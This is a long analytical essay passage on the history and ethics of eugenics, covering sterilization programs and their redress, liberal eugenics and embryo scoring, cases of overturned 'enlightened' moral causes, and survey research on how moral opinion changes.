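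- **Emergency.** Most people who believe in rights accept that a catastrophe can override them, as when a health officer quarantines a healthy family. Eugenicists thought that hereditary decline was such a catastrophe.
- **Self-defense.** A society may protect itself against a serious threat, and eugenicists described the children of the "unfit" as one.
- **Moral status.** Eugenicists could believe in rights and deny that the people they sterilized had them, or had them in full.

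Few supporters could check the biology, so they relied on epistemic deference, which means believing something because a person or profession regarded as reliable says it. Everyone has to do this. Buchanan thinks the deference to eugenicists was undue because some had interests at stake and others weren't experts on the subject. In Carrie Buck's case, Holmes deferred to a legislature that had relied on men like Laughlin, so none of them had examined the evidence carefully.

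Buchanan wants moral philosophers to spend less time refining principles and more time studying how institutions spread false beliefs. Several philosophers criticized his article in a 2020 online discussion. Phil Reed argued that setting rights aside in an emergency puts the general good above rights, so the usual explanation still holds. He also doubted that anyone saw Carrie Buck as a mortal threat, and wondered whether the talk of emergency was an excuse. Stephen Kershnar objected that Buchanan never shows that his remedy would have worked. Whoever decided which research deserved extra suspicion could also be biased.

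Reed's suspicion seems fair for some supporters but not for others. Albert Priddy wanted protection from lawsuits, and Virginia's governor wanted to save money, so neither needed to believe in a catastrophe. But a schoolteacher who read Sidney Webb's figures in 1907 and trusted them had good reason to be frightened. Moral status is the weakest of the three examples of factual error, because a person can be right about other people's abilities and still be wrong to conclude that they have fewer rights.

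*Knowing what justice means and being committed to it*, a reply to Buchanan's related work on political beliefs, addresses how firmly people can grasp justice if they don't see injustice in front of them. Holmes is a good example. He wrote that Carrie had received due process, even though the trial record showed that her lawyer had called no witnesses, which he could have found odd without knowing any biology.

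Even so, Buchanan's account suggests how a eugenicist might pass a moral test. Nearly everyone, including Holmes and most of his critics, would agree that a city may quarantine a man with a deadly infection and that a doctor may not operate on a healthy woman for no reason. Holmes would therefore match the panel on both questions. His mistake appears only when he has to decide for himself whether Carrie Buck is more like the infected man or the healthy woman.

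### How long it would take to eliminate a recessive gene

The eugenicist Reginald Punnett helped produce a strong biological objection to sterilization. Aylward and colleagues report that he told an international eugenics congress in 1912 that feeblemindedness strictly followed Mendel's rules and was a promising target for elimination. He proposed to eliminate it by keeping the sexes apart. In 1917 he published a discouraging estimate of how long elimination would take.

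A recessive condition appears only in people who inherit the harmful version of a gene from both parents. People with one harmful copy, called carriers, are healthy but can pass it on. Let q be the harmful version's share of all copies of the gene in the population. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, a share q² of children will have the condition and a share 2q(1 − q) will be carriers. If 1% of people have the condition, q is 0.1 and another 18% are carriers.

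Now suppose that no affected person has children. The parents of the next generation all come from the unaffected, who make up 1 − q² of the population. Half of the carriers' copies are harmful, so the new share is:

q(1 − q) / (1 − q²) = q / (1 + q)

So 1/q rises by one each generation, and after n generations the harmful version's share is q / (1 + nq). If the share starts at 0.1, 1/q starts at 10. Cutting the condition to one person in 10,000 requires 1/q to reach 100, which takes 90 generations.

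| Generations | Years, at 30 per generation | Harmful share of copies | Affected people per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.091 | 826 |
| 10 | 300 | 0.050 | 250 |
| 22 | 660 | 0.031 | 98 |
| 90 | 2,700 | 0.010 | 10 |

Progress is slow because healthy carriers have nine-tenths of the harmful gene copies at the start, and 81% of affected children have two healthy carriers as parents. Frank Gill had noticed much the same thing among his patients in Lancashire.

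A recessive condition becomes harder to breed out as it becomes rarer. Phenylketonuria, a recessive condition that affects roughly one baby in 10,000, causes severe intellectual disability if untreated. Preventing everyone who has it from having children would cut cases by only about 2% in a generation. In the 1950s doctors found that a special diet prevents most of the harm, so a hereditary condition can be treatable.

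Eugenicists, including Fisher, replied that the first generation mattered more than the ninetieth. In the table, cases fall by about 17% after one generation, from 1,000 to 826. In a country with a million affected people, that would mean about 174,000 fewer. If affected people tend to marry each other, as many eugenicists believed, they carry a larger share of the harmful copies, and the first drop is larger.

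The reply's arithmetic is correct, so the calculation could not settle the matter. It can be used to predict what a sterilization program would achieve, but people still have to decide what they may do to achieve it. Anyone who thinks a state may sterilize people for the public good could reasonably find 17% worth having. A determined eugenicist could even conclude that the state should also find and restrict the carriers, who in this example are nearly a fifth of the population.

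The premise was also false, because feeblemindedness did not depend on one recessive gene. Heron (1913), in *Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*, had attacked the American research behind the claim four years before Punnett's calculation. The rule that "weakness should marry strength" alarmed him because, if the American theory was right, such marriages would produce healthy-looking carriers and hide the defect for generations. By 1928, newspaper readers in New Zealand could learn from an article, *Mental Deficiency*, that Thomas Hunt Morgan considered the single-gene claim extravagant. New Zealand's government dropped a sterilization proposal that year.

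Disproving the single-gene theory did not end the case for eugenics either. *Genetics, Medicine, And Practical Eugenics* (1948) argued that traits influenced by many genes, such as intelligence and resistance to disease, matter more to society than rare hereditary diseases do. Farmers improve such traits in cattle without eliminating any particular gene. But they do it by choosing which animals in the whole herd may breed, and few eugenicists had dared to ask for that power over people.

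### What the geneticists kept in 1939

Left-wing biologists in Britain were among the harshest critics of the organized movement. Aylward and colleagues quote Lancelot Hogben, who called the Eugenics Society a home of "ancestor worship, anti-Semitism, colour prejudice, anti-feminism, snobbery" and resistance to better education. J. B. S. Haldane was more measured, writing in *Heredity and Politics* (1938) that human heredity was far more complicated than many people thought, and that applying the little that was known too early would only discredit genetics.

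In September 1939, Hogben, Haldane and twenty-one other scientists published a statement in *Nature* now called the geneticists' manifesto. They condemned race prejudice and the doctrine that good or bad genes belong to particular peoples. They also argued that nobody can compare people's heredity fairly while some grow up rich and others poor.

The manifesto supported eugenic aims, though some accounts describe it as a rejection of eugenics. Bodmer and colleagues point out that it opened with the question of how to improve the world's population genetically. The signatories thought it possible to raise the average person nearly to the level of the best people then alive within a fairly small number of generations. They wanted parents to have access to voluntary sterilization, contraception and artificial insemination. Bodmer and colleagues note that this goes far beyond Fisher's family allowances.

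Critics accused Bodmer and colleagues of defending Fisher. The comparison does help him, but it is fair to the manifesto. By 1939 the geneticists who signed it had rejected racism, class prejudice and much of the eugenics movement's bad science, yet they still shared the movement's aim of breeding better people.

### Courts, war crimes and patients' rights

In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down a law that allowed the state to sterilize people with three serious convictions. Jack Skinner had been convicted once of stealing chickens and twice of armed robbery. The law exempted embezzlers, so the state could sterilize a man who repeatedly stole chickens but not a clerk who repeatedly stole from an employer. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that marriage and procreation are basic civil rights, and warned of what the power to sterilize could do in "evil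 or reckless hands". But the Court has never formally overruled *Buck v. Bell*.

The Nazi crimes discredited the word "eugenics" only gradually. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, eugenics societies around the world changed their names and moderated their aims after the war. The American Eugenics Society kept its name until the early 1970s. Lionel Penrose, who held the chair that Galton had endowed at University College London, disliked its title, but it remained a chair of eugenics until 1963.

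Governments kept sterilizing people for decades after 1945. North Carolina sterilized about 7,600 people between 1929 and 1974, most of them after 1945. Sweden's program lasted until 1975. Japan's parliament passed a Eugenic Protection Law in 1948, when the Nazis' crimes were already widely known. Doctors sterilized about 25,000 people under it, about 16,500 of them without their consent, before parliament removed the eugenic provisions in 1996.

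In the United States, patients and their families did much to end involuntary sterilization. In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Alabama sterilized two Black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, aged fourteen and twelve. Their mother, who could not read, had signed the form with an X and thought she was agreeing to contraceptive injections. The family sued. Federal rules later required informed consent and a waiting period, and barred the use of federal money to sterilize anyone under twenty-one. Disabled people were organizing at about the same time. Wikler and Palmer describe how they came to see themselves as a group with common interests and had their own leaders and newsletters.

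The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the official end of involuntary eugenic sterilization in the United States to the late 1970s, but adds that the practice may continue covertly in some institutions. Wilson (2020), in *Eugenics, Disability, and Bioethics*, cites later sterilizations of Black and Latina women in California prisons and of girls and women with intellectual disabilities in Australia.

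Apologies and compensation came later still. Sweden agreed to compensate victims in 1999, two years after newspaper articles about the program shocked the country. Virginia's governor apologized in 2002, on the seventy-fifth anniversary of *Buck v. Bell*. North Carolina approved payments in 2013, Virginia in 2015 and California in 2021. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the old law had been unconstitutional, and parliament then agreed to pay each surviving victim 15 million yen, about $100,000. Scientific societies have also examined their links to eugenics. Britain's Genetics Society approached independent historians in 2021, and Aylward and colleagues published the results in 2026.

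### Whether argument or shock ended it

Scientific argument persuaded many geneticists that the old family studies were worthless, and by 1936 a committee of American neurologists found no scientific basis for a sterilization program. But the American laws stayed in force, and many of the scientists who made the criticisms still hoped for a better eugenics.

North Carolina did most of its sterilizing after the war, and Japan started a new program, so shock at the Nazi crimes was probably not the main reason eugenics ended, though it is the popular explanation. Officials apparently thought those crimes had little to do with their own work. The shock did more to damage the movement's reputation, because opponents could compare eugenics to what the Nazis had done, and politicians wanted to avoid that comparison.

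The growth of patients' rights explains the timing better than either of these explanations. In several countries, forced sterilization declined when patients could refuse treatment, find lawyers and get newspaper coverage. George Mallory had made the same moral argument to Priddy in 1917, but in 1973 the Relf family was able to take it to federal court, where they won.

Other causes included the closing of large institutions and the arrival of the contraceptive pill, and nobody has measured how much each contributed. Still, the people who had most to lose from sterilization gained some power, and educated opinion partly followed. That order of events makes it unlikely that educated people rejected eugenics through reasoning alone.

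### The case for liberal eugenics

Liberal eugenicists such as Nicholas Agar and Julian Savulescu reject the old programs but still aim for healthier and more capable children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the contrasts they draw with the past: parents would decide instead of the state, they would act for the good of their own child or family, different parents could choose differently, and the science would be sound.

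Their argument starts from the duty of parents to have a sick child treated. If a couple using in vitro fertilization (IVF) can choose between an embryo with a fatal disease and one without it, the same concern for a child's health seems to favor the healthy one. Some defenders then ask why parents should stop at disease. A good memory can improve a child's life more than freedom from mild asthma does, and few people object when parents pay for a better school to improve a child's memory. In 2001 Savulescu proposed that parents have a moral obligation to select, of the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. He does not think the law should enforce this obligation.

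Sparrow (2011), in *A Not-So-New Eugenics*, argues that Savulescu and his fellow philosopher John Harris are closer to the old eugenics than they admit. His argument runs as follows:

1. They hold that parents should choose the child with the best prospects.
2. A child's prospects depend on society as well as on genes. In a racist society, a child with the dominant group's skin color will usually have an easier life, and in a sexist society so will a boy.
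3. It is often easier to choose a different embryo than to change society.
4. So in much of Europe, North America and Australia, parents should choose tall white boys, probably with blond hair and blue eyes.

Savulescu replies that we should fight injustice by changing society rather than children. Sparrow answers that parents would then have to accept a worse life for their own child for the sake of a social goal, which liberal eugenicists said they would never require. He adds that a stranger's spare embryo may have better prospects than any of a couple's own, in which case the principle seems to require everyone to raise the same "best" child.

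Sparrow's argument counts against an obligation to have the best child, but much less against letting parents avoid serious disease in their children. Agar can support letting parents screen for a fatal illness without telling anyone to choose a white boy.

Disability scholars object even to some screening for disease. Wilson describes the argument that ending a pregnancy because of a disability expresses a very negative view of people who have it. The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock replied that a woman who takes folic acid to prevent spina bifida does not insult people who have it. Wilson sees a difference, because folic acid protects a child the woman is going to have, while an abortion ends a pregnancy she otherwise wanted. He also quotes Adrienne Asch, a blind bioethicist, who found it demoralizing that society would rather detect and abort disabled fetuses than make room for disabled people.

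Wikler and Palmer interpret the parents more kindly. Before a child exists, parents can only compare lists of attributes, and they naturally prefer the healthier list. Once they have a child, they love that child, whatever the child's attributes. This is probably how most parents think, but it may not comfort a disabled adult who notices that people keep rejecting the lists that include disabilities.

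### Choosing among embryos in 2025 and 2026

The dispute became much less theoretical in 2025, when American companies began advertising embryo scores for traits as well as diseases. The scores add up the small effects of thousands of genetic differences. In June, Nucleus Genomics began offering couples a comparison of their embryos that included scores for height and intelligence. Herasight launched the next month and charged up to $50,000. That autumn, Nucleus ran ads on the New York subway with the slogan "Have Your Best Baby", which is roughly Savulescu's principle.

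People disagree partly about whether the scores work. Karavani, Carmi and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the top-scoring embryo from a typical batch would average only about 2.5 IQ points above the others. Companies now claim larger gains from better data. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics said in 2024 that the evidence did not yet support using such scores in the clinic. The scores are also less accurate for people without European ancestry, because most of the data come from Europeans. Couples can't check these claims themselves, so they must trust experts, some of whom sell the test.

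The moral argument would continue even if polygenic scores were perfect. Defenders say the choice belongs to the parents. *genomic emancipation contra eugenics* accepts that eugenics went about as badly as it could have, and proposes an ideology of parental choice with safeguards against each idea that led to that outcome. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction*, a 2021 paper that Savulescu wrote with Sarah Munday, identifies two great evils in past policies: they implied that less healthy people's lives had less value, and they took reproductive decisions away from the people concerned.

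Commercial screening avoids the second evil more easily than the first. Lazarus (2026), a psychiatrist, argues that the practice of ranking human worth by fitness never fully disappeared and "simply evolved". Aylward and colleagues write of a contemporary revival of eugenics and want genetics organizations to combat it. Wikler's question about who benefits also applies, because at a price of $50,000, rich families would get whatever advantage the scores offer and poor families would not.

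Nearly all supporters and critics of embryo screening still reject forced sterilization, and they reject killing disabled people to improve the population even more firmly. There are a few exceptions on sterilization. Kershnar defended sterilizing people with severe cognitive disabilities in the discussion of Buchanan's article. The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly, who later went to work for Herasight, argued in *Defending eugenics* (2018) that the evidence in *Buck v. Bell* was flimsy but the ruling's moral foundations were defensible. He meant sterilizing people who can't make competent choices, when the surgery carries little risk and either benefits them or prevents the birth of children who would probably impose serious harm on others. Wilson's *Eugenics Undefended* identifies seven basic flaws in Anomaly's paper, beginning with its failure to give any positive argument for eugenics.

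People also agree more on the principle than on how to apply it. Courts in many American states can still authorize the sterilization of a disabled adult at a guardian's request, and the disabled person may have no say. Judges no longer cite the good of the race, and usually reason that sterilization is in the person's own interest.

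## How often enlightened moral causes have been overturned

Eugenics proves that a moral cause with educated support can turn out terribly, but one case can't show how often that happens. To estimate the frequency, we need more cases and a rule for choosing them that both defenders and critics of the agreement test could apply.

### What counts as a case

A cause belongs on the list if it meets three conditions:

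1. It was a moral position. Its supporters said how people ought to treat one another, and not only that some method worked.
2. Educated people promoted it as ahead of common opinion.
3. People later widely rejected it as wrong, and not only as useless or expensive.

Without the condition about morality, every discarded medical treatment would count, and the list would mostly show that medicine used to be bad. The condition about educated support excludes witch trials and slavery, which were old customs rather than reforms.

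Six causes seem at first to belong beside eugenics. Four of them meet the conditions.

### Solitary confinement

In 1787 a group of Philadelphia reformers, many of them Quakers, founded a society to relieve the miseries of prisoners. Jails crowded men, women and children into filthy rooms, and courts relied heavily on whipping and hanging. The reformers wanted each prisoner to live alone in a clean cell, where he could reflect on his crimes and repent. One of the founders was the physician Benjamin Rush, who had already written against slavery.

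Pennsylvania opened Eastern State Penitentiary on this plan in 1829. Prisoners ate, worked and exercised alone, often for years, and guards hooded them on the rare occasions they left their cells. Architects copied the design for about 300 prisons worldwide.

Officials at the prison in Auburn, New York, had already tried solitary confinement in 1821, when they shut about eighty men in cells with nothing to do. Five died within a year, at least one went mad, and the governor eventually pardoned twenty-six of the others. The Philadelphia reformers thought work would prevent such harm, so they let their prisoners weave or make shoes. Charles Dickens, who visited Eastern State in 1842, believed the people who designed the system meant well but had no idea what they were doing. He judged it "immeasurably worse than any torture of the body". Pennsylvania formally gave up the system in 1913.

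This cause counts as overturned because hardly anyone still claims, as the reformers did, that years alone in a cell are a kindness. Prisons still isolate people, including tens of thousands in the United States, but officials now defend isolation as a punishment or a way of keeping order. United Nations rules adopted in 2015 forbid isolating anyone for more than fifteen days in a row.

### Boarding schools for Native American children

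Richard Henry Pratt, an army officer, opened the Carlisle Indian Industrial School in Pennsylvania in 1879. The staff cut the children's hair, gave them English names and punished them for speaking their own languages. In an 1892 speech Pratt summed up his aim as "Kill the Indian in him, and save the man."

Pratt used the slogan, which sounds brutal now, to argue against people who thought the only good Indian was a dead one. He believed that Native American children could do anything white children could if they grew up in the same surroundings, and he opposed racial segregation. His supporters included Quakers, Protestant ministers and other reformers who called themselves Friends of the Indian. Pratt thought heredity determined almost nothing about a person, the opposite of what eugenicists believed, but both causes gave officials power over families that had done nothing wrong.

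Many of those families resisted. Congress let officials withhold food rations from parents who kept their children at home, and in 1895 the army imprisoned nineteen Hopi men on Alcatraz, partly for refusing to send theirs to school. A 1928 report commissioned by the government described underfed children in crowded dormitories, doing heavy work to keep the schools running. In 2024 the Interior Department counted 417 federal boarding schools that operated between 1819 and 1969, and at least 973 children who died there. President Joe Biden apologized that October. The schools meet all three conditions.

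### Prohibition and lobotomy

Campaigners for Prohibition wanted to protect women and children from drunken men, and many educated reformers supported them. The economist and eugenicist Irving Fisher wrote three books in favor of Prohibition. From January 1920 the Eighteenth Amendment banned the making and selling of alcoholic drinks. Americans probably drank less, at least at first, but gangsters took over the trade and some drinkers died of poisoned industrial alcohol. The country repealed the ban in December 1933.

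Prohibition had a moral purpose, but it doesn't count as a moral cause later rejected, because most people who call it a mistake mean that it didn't work. Libertarians object that the state shouldn't tell adults what to drink, but much of the public accepts bans on other drugs. Few people think the campaigners wronged anybody as Virginia wronged Carrie Buck by sterilizing her.

Lobotomy doesn't count either, because its supporters were mainly making a medical claim. The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced the operation in 1935, and American surgeons performed it on roughly 40,000 people. Supporters relied on the moral rule that a doctor may operate on a patient who can't consent if the operation will relieve serious suffering, and doctors still follow that rule in emergencies. Doctors gave up lobotomy because it left many patients apathetic or childlike, and because drugs for psychosis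 arrived in the 1950s.

*Avoiding Moral Fads?* blames lobotomy on bad moral thinking as well as bad medicine. That seems fair in the case of hospitals that used the operation to quiet difficult patients. But if lobotomy counts as an overturned moral cause, bloodletting probably does too.

### Forced sterilization in India

Forced sterilization also had educated supporters who worried about population size rather than heredity. The best known was Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist and the author of *The Population Bomb* (1968). *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* quotes him on a proposal to sterilize all Indian men with three or more children. He thought the United States should have encouraged it and offered helicopters, surgical instruments and doctors. He wrote that this was perhaps "coercion in a good cause".

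India did something similar after June 1975, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency and suspended civil liberties. Her son Sanjay gave each state a quota of sterilizations. Officials withheld pay from government employees who had neither had the operation nor persuaded enough other people to have it. Some people needed a sterilization certificate to renew a driving license or get free hospital treatment. Police picked up poor men at railway stations and bus stops, sometimes without asking whether they were married.

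*Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* puts the number of people sterilized at about eight million over two years and guesses that well under half were willing. That total is probably too low, because the Shah Commission, which investigated the Emergency after it ended in March 1977, counted about 8.1 million sterilizations in the second year alone. The commission also counted 1,774 deaths connected with the program.

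The essay overstates Ehrlich's influence when it concludes that his ideas led to several million forced sterilizations. India had run a national family planning program since 1952, and its politicians had their own reasons for wanting fewer births. But many educated people outside India shared Ehrlich's outlook. According to the essay, the World Bank made its help conditional on more sterilizations, and the Ford and Rockefeller Foundations paid for much of the campaign. The main concern in a *Washington Post* article from the time was that force would turn Indians against birth control. The article quoted a European economist who called compulsory sterilization "an obscenity" but still thought India had to make birth control compulsory.

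Indians voted out Gandhi's government in March 1977, partly because of the sterilizations. In 1994, at a United Nations conference in Cairo, 179 governments agreed that couples should decide freely how many children to have. China nevertheless enforced its one-child policy until the end of 2015.

People seem to have rejected the coercion without holding it against those who recommended it. Ehrlich won a MacArthur grant and the Crafoord Prize in 1990, and the Royal Society elected him in 2012. University College London took Galton's name off a building in 2020, although Galton never proposed anything like the Indian campaign. Coercive population control still meets the conditions, since very few people would now defend what the police did at those railway stations.

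### The French petitions of 1977

In January 1977 *Le Monde* published an open letter in defense of three men who had spent more than three years in custody awaiting trial for sexual acts with children under fifteen. The signatories included Jean-Paul Sartre, Simone de Beauvoir, Roland Barthes and Gilles Deleuze. The writer Gabriel Matzneff later said he had drafted the letter. That spring, Michel Foucault and Jacques Derrida were among the signers of another letter asking the commission revising the penal code to loosen the law on sex with minors.

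The campaigners argued that the law was inconsistent, because courts could hold a thirteen-year-old responsible for a crime but would not accept that the same child could consent to sex. Philosophers often recommend this kind of reasoning. Rehren and Blunden describe Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell's theory that moral progress happens when people notice they are treating similar cases differently and give up the less defensible of their two judgments. The French campaigners wrongly gave up the judgment that a thirteen-year-old cannot consent to sex, when they could have concluded that courts should be gentler with thirteen-year-olds.

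The campaign also attacked a law that set a higher age of consent for gay sex than for straight sex. France abolished that difference in 1982, and few people there now want to restore it. Opinion on sex between adults and children moved against the campaigners. In 2020 the publisher Vanessa Springora described in a memoir how Matzneff had abused her when she was fourteen, and in 2021 France made nearly all sex between an adult and a child under fifteen a crime, whether or not the child agreed.

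The petitions on sex with children never persuaded the public or changed the law, so they did much less harm than the other causes. They count as an enlightened moral cause because the signatories were among the most admired thinkers in Europe and saw themselves as more enlightened than their opponents.

### Beside the causes that won

A fair list also needs causes that people came to accept and causes that still divide them. The dispute over laws against interracial marriage is a recent example of one that was settled. *Measuring change and stability in personal culture using panel data* notes that more than 40% of American adults favored such a law in 1972. Support was so low three decades later that researchers stopped asking about it.

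| Cause | A moral position? | Educated people promoted it as ahead of opinion? | People later rejected it as wrong? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eugenic sterilization | Yes | Yes | Yes | Overturned |
| Solitary confinement as a humane reform | Yes | Yes | Yes, though prisons still use it as punishment | Overturned |
| Boarding schools to assimilate Native American children | Yes | Yes | Yes | Overturned |
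| Coercive population control | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Overturned |
| Legalizing sex between adults and children | Yes | Yes | Yes | Overturned |
| Prohibition | Yes | Yes | No, mostly as a failure | Doesn't count |
| Lobotomy | Mostly medical | Yes | Yes | Doesn't count |
| Abolishing slavery | Yes | Yes | No | Vindicated |
| Votes for women | Yes | Yes | No | Vindicated |
| Legal interracial marriage | Yes | Yes | No | Vindicated |
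| Legal gay sex | Yes | Yes | No, though dozens of countries still punish it | Vindicated in much of the world |
| Legal abortion | Yes | Yes | No agreement | Disputed |
| Assisted dying | Yes | Yes | No agreement | Disputed |
| Abolishing the death penalty | Yes | Yes | No agreement | Disputed |
| Giving up meat | Yes | Yes | No agreement | Disputed |

"Vindicated" here means only that most people came round.

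### Why the table gives no base rate

People later overturned five of the nine settled causes, or 56%. That figure is almost meaningless as a base rate, which here would be the share of all educated moral causes that people later overturned.

The main obstacle is that nobody kept a list of every moral reform that educated people proposed. For each cause in the table, there were probably dozens of others that a few pamphleteers took up and everyone forgot. Historians could do better by drawing a random sample from an archive, such as the petitions sent to the British House of Commons in the nineteenth century, and only then finding out what became of each proposal. They would still miss any cause whose supporters didn't write petitions, and the disputed cases would remain unsettled.

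The causes in both halves of the table were also chosen with hindsight. Solitary confinement is there because it ended badly, and votes for women because the campaign succeeded. Someone who drew up the same table in 1925 would probably have listed Prohibition as a victory, since it was in the Constitution, and might well have listed eugenics as one too. Campaigners who say that history is on their side are claiming to know where their cause will appear in a future table. In *You can't always tell when you're on the right side of history* (2024), the British journalist James O'Malley asks whether he would have marched for civil rights at Selma in 1965. He would like to think so, but suspects that he might have kept quiet or even doubted the cause.

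Even with a complete list, the overturned share would depend on how finely the historian divided the causes. Abolition could count as four causes instead of one: ending the Atlantic slave trade, freeing slaves in the British colonies, freeing them in the United States, and freeing the Russian serfs. The share then falls to five in twelve, or 42%. If we leave abolition whole and divide eugenics into forced sterilization, marriage bans, confinement and racial immigration quotas, the share rises to eight in twelve, or 67%.

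A dialogue in *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* shows how much people care about what counts as part of a cause. Beroe argues that if forced sterilization discredits eugenics, it should discredit environmentalism ten times as much, because environmentalists had ten times as many people sterilized. Adraste finds this absurd, because sterilizing Indians is easy to separate from saving whales. Beroe replies that sterilizing hospital patients is just as easy to separate from running a sperm bank for talented people. Each wants to separate the cause she likes from its abuses without allowing the same for the other cause. The French petitions raise the same difficulty, because they combined a demand that people now accept with one that horrifies them.

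### What surveys show about moral change

Surveys avoid some of these problems because researchers wrote the questions before anyone knew which way opinion would go. The most useful is the General Social Survey (GSS), in which interviewers have asked representative samples of American adults many of the same questions since 1972.

Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, used every suitable question that interviewers had asked at least four times over at least twenty years. That gave him 283 measures, of which 224 concerned opinions or attitudes. He called an answer liberal if self-described liberals were more likely to give it. Americans born in the 1980s and 1990s were more liberal than those born before 1930 on 62% of the opinion measures and more conservative on 5%. The rest had no political slant or hadn't changed.

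The deaths of older people explain only part of the change in opinion. When Hout followed the same birth groups over time, their opinions became more liberal on 51% of the measures and more conservative on 11%. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* likewise points out that moral opinion has changed too fast for generational replacement to explain, so many people must have changed their minds.

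Conservatives also changed their moral views, but later. Marginal Revolution's *Claims about polarization* (2019) quotes a paper by the sociologists Delia Baldassarri and Barum Park, who found that Democrats adopt progressive views on moral issues early and Republicans adopt them more slowly. The gap between the parties widens while Democrats are moving and narrows as Republicans catch up. Someone looking only at the early years would think the parties were moving apart for good. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2024), in *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions*, describe a hypothesis that support for these views follows an S-shaped curve in each group, with the conservatives' curve some years behind the liberals'.

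But opinion has hardly changed on some of the most bitterly disputed issues in American politics. In Hout's ranking of the 283 measures by how much they changed, abortion came 237th and gun regulation 251st.

### Who holds the winning views first

These results don't yet show that a thoughtful minority leads, because being liberal is not the same as being educated or clever. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2023) examines both ideology and cognitive ability. The paper comes from a group of researchers, mostly in Sweden, who have a theory of why some moral views spread. They propose that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty appeal to nearly everyone, while arguments about authority, loyalty and purity appeal mainly to conservatives. A view that people can defend on grounds of harm, fairness or liberty should therefore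 spread, and liberals should adopt it first.

To test this, the researchers measured which side of each issue had more widely appealing arguments. They asked volunteers which arguments could be used for a view and which for the opposite view. Suppose a volunteer considers four kinds of argument (harm, violence, fairness and liberty) and says two support a policy and one supports rejecting it. The policy's score from that volunteer is 2/4 − 1/4, or 0.25. The average over all volunteers is the policy's "argument advantage". Liberals and conservatives give nearly the same scores because they are judging which arguments fit a view, not whether the view is right.

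The study covered 35 moral policies in the GSS. For each one, the researchers estimated how support varied with the survey year, how liberal or conservative respondents were, and their scores on a test of verbal ability. They adjusted for education, income, age, sex, race and media use. Then they checked whether the policies with a larger argument advantage were also the ones that gained support over time and had more support among liberals and people with higher verbal scores.

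| What the researchers compared with argument advantage | Correlation across 35 policies |
|---|---|
| Growth in support over time | 0.79 |
| Greater support among liberals | 0.80 |
| Greater support among people with high verbal ability | 0.85 |

A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The share of people who wanted public libraries to remove a book favoring homosexuality fell from 40% in 1974 to 14% in 2018. Liberals and people with high verbal scores were the least likely to want it removed. Support for allowing abortion for any reason rose from 35% in 1978 to 52% in 2018, a bigger change than Hout's ranking suggests, perhaps because he measured attitudes to abortion differently.

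The table doesn't directly compare growth in support with verbal ability, but its figures put a limit on how weak that relationship can be. If two quantities have correlations of 0.79 and 0.85 with a third, their correlation with each other must be at least

0.79 × 0.85 − √((1 − 0.79²)(1 − 0.85²)) ≈ 0.35

Among these policies, the ones that verbally able people favored tended to gain support. The true figure is probably well above 0.35.

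The evidence on education itself is more mixed. *The Value Clarification Hypothesis*, which also uses the GSS, finds that education strongly predicts liberal moral attitudes among people who call themselves liberal, but that the link is very different among conservatives. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts progressive views but only after college* (2026) reports on a study that followed people from age 17 to 29. Those who went to college became less traditional, especially the more intelligent ones, while those who never went became slightly more traditional. We can't tell from the study whether college helps intelligent people see through bad arguments or whether they are quicker to pick up the opinions of the people around them.

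Talking about politics seems to have a similar effect. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) compared people who often talk about politics with people who seldom do, using 81 moral issues from the GSS and 27 from another national survey. Liberals who often talked about politics were more likely to hold the liberal view than liberals who seldom did, but talking made little difference among conservatives.

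### A forecast

Because explaining past changes is easier than predicting new ones, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) published forecasts for 102 moral questions in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* before the next round of the GSS came out. Interviewers asked 60 of the questions again, and the forecasts got the direction of change right for 68% of them, compared with 60% for extending past trends and 50% for guessing.

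That is a modest success for a year that was hard to forecast. Because of the pandemic, the survey moved from interviews to online forms and its response rate fell from 60% to 17%. The police murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol also seem to have shifted some opinions suddenly. When the researchers left out 14 questions related to those events, the success rate rose to 76%, but they decided to do this only after seeing the results. The forecasts covered just three years, and the theory should do better over longer periods, in which single events matter less.

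The theory also offers a reason why some causes stay in the disputed part of the table. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Pontus Strimling says that opinion on euthanasia and on banning pornography moves slowly because both sides have powerful arguments.

Taken alone, the survey evidence would strongly support trusting an educated minority. On a list of questions that nobody chose for their outcomes, the views that liberals and verbally able people favored have usually gained ground for half a century.

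### Why a view can spread without being right

The forecasters' theory doesn't assume that the winning view is correct, and this is easiest to see in its mathematics. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, set out a simple model. Let l be the share of liberals who hold the view with the argument advantage, c the share of conservatives who hold it, and p the share of the whole population. At each step a fraction d of people hear an argument for someone else's view, and those who disagree with it switch with probability s. But liberals are harder to talk out of the view with the advantage, and their chance of abandoning it is only (1 − a)s, where a is the size of the advantage. The changes at each step are:

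- liberals: ds[(1 − l)p − (1 − a)l(1 − p)]
- conservatives: ds(p − c)

Suppose half the population is liberal and half conservative, half of each group holds the view, a is 0.5 and ds is 0.1. In the first step, support rises from 50% to 51.25% among liberals and stays at 50% among conservatives. In the next step, conservatives begin to follow, because the people they talk to now hold the view slightly more often than they do. Eventually nearly everyone holds it. The outcome depends on which arguments people find persuasive, and the equations would apply equally to a terrible idea with persuasive arguments.

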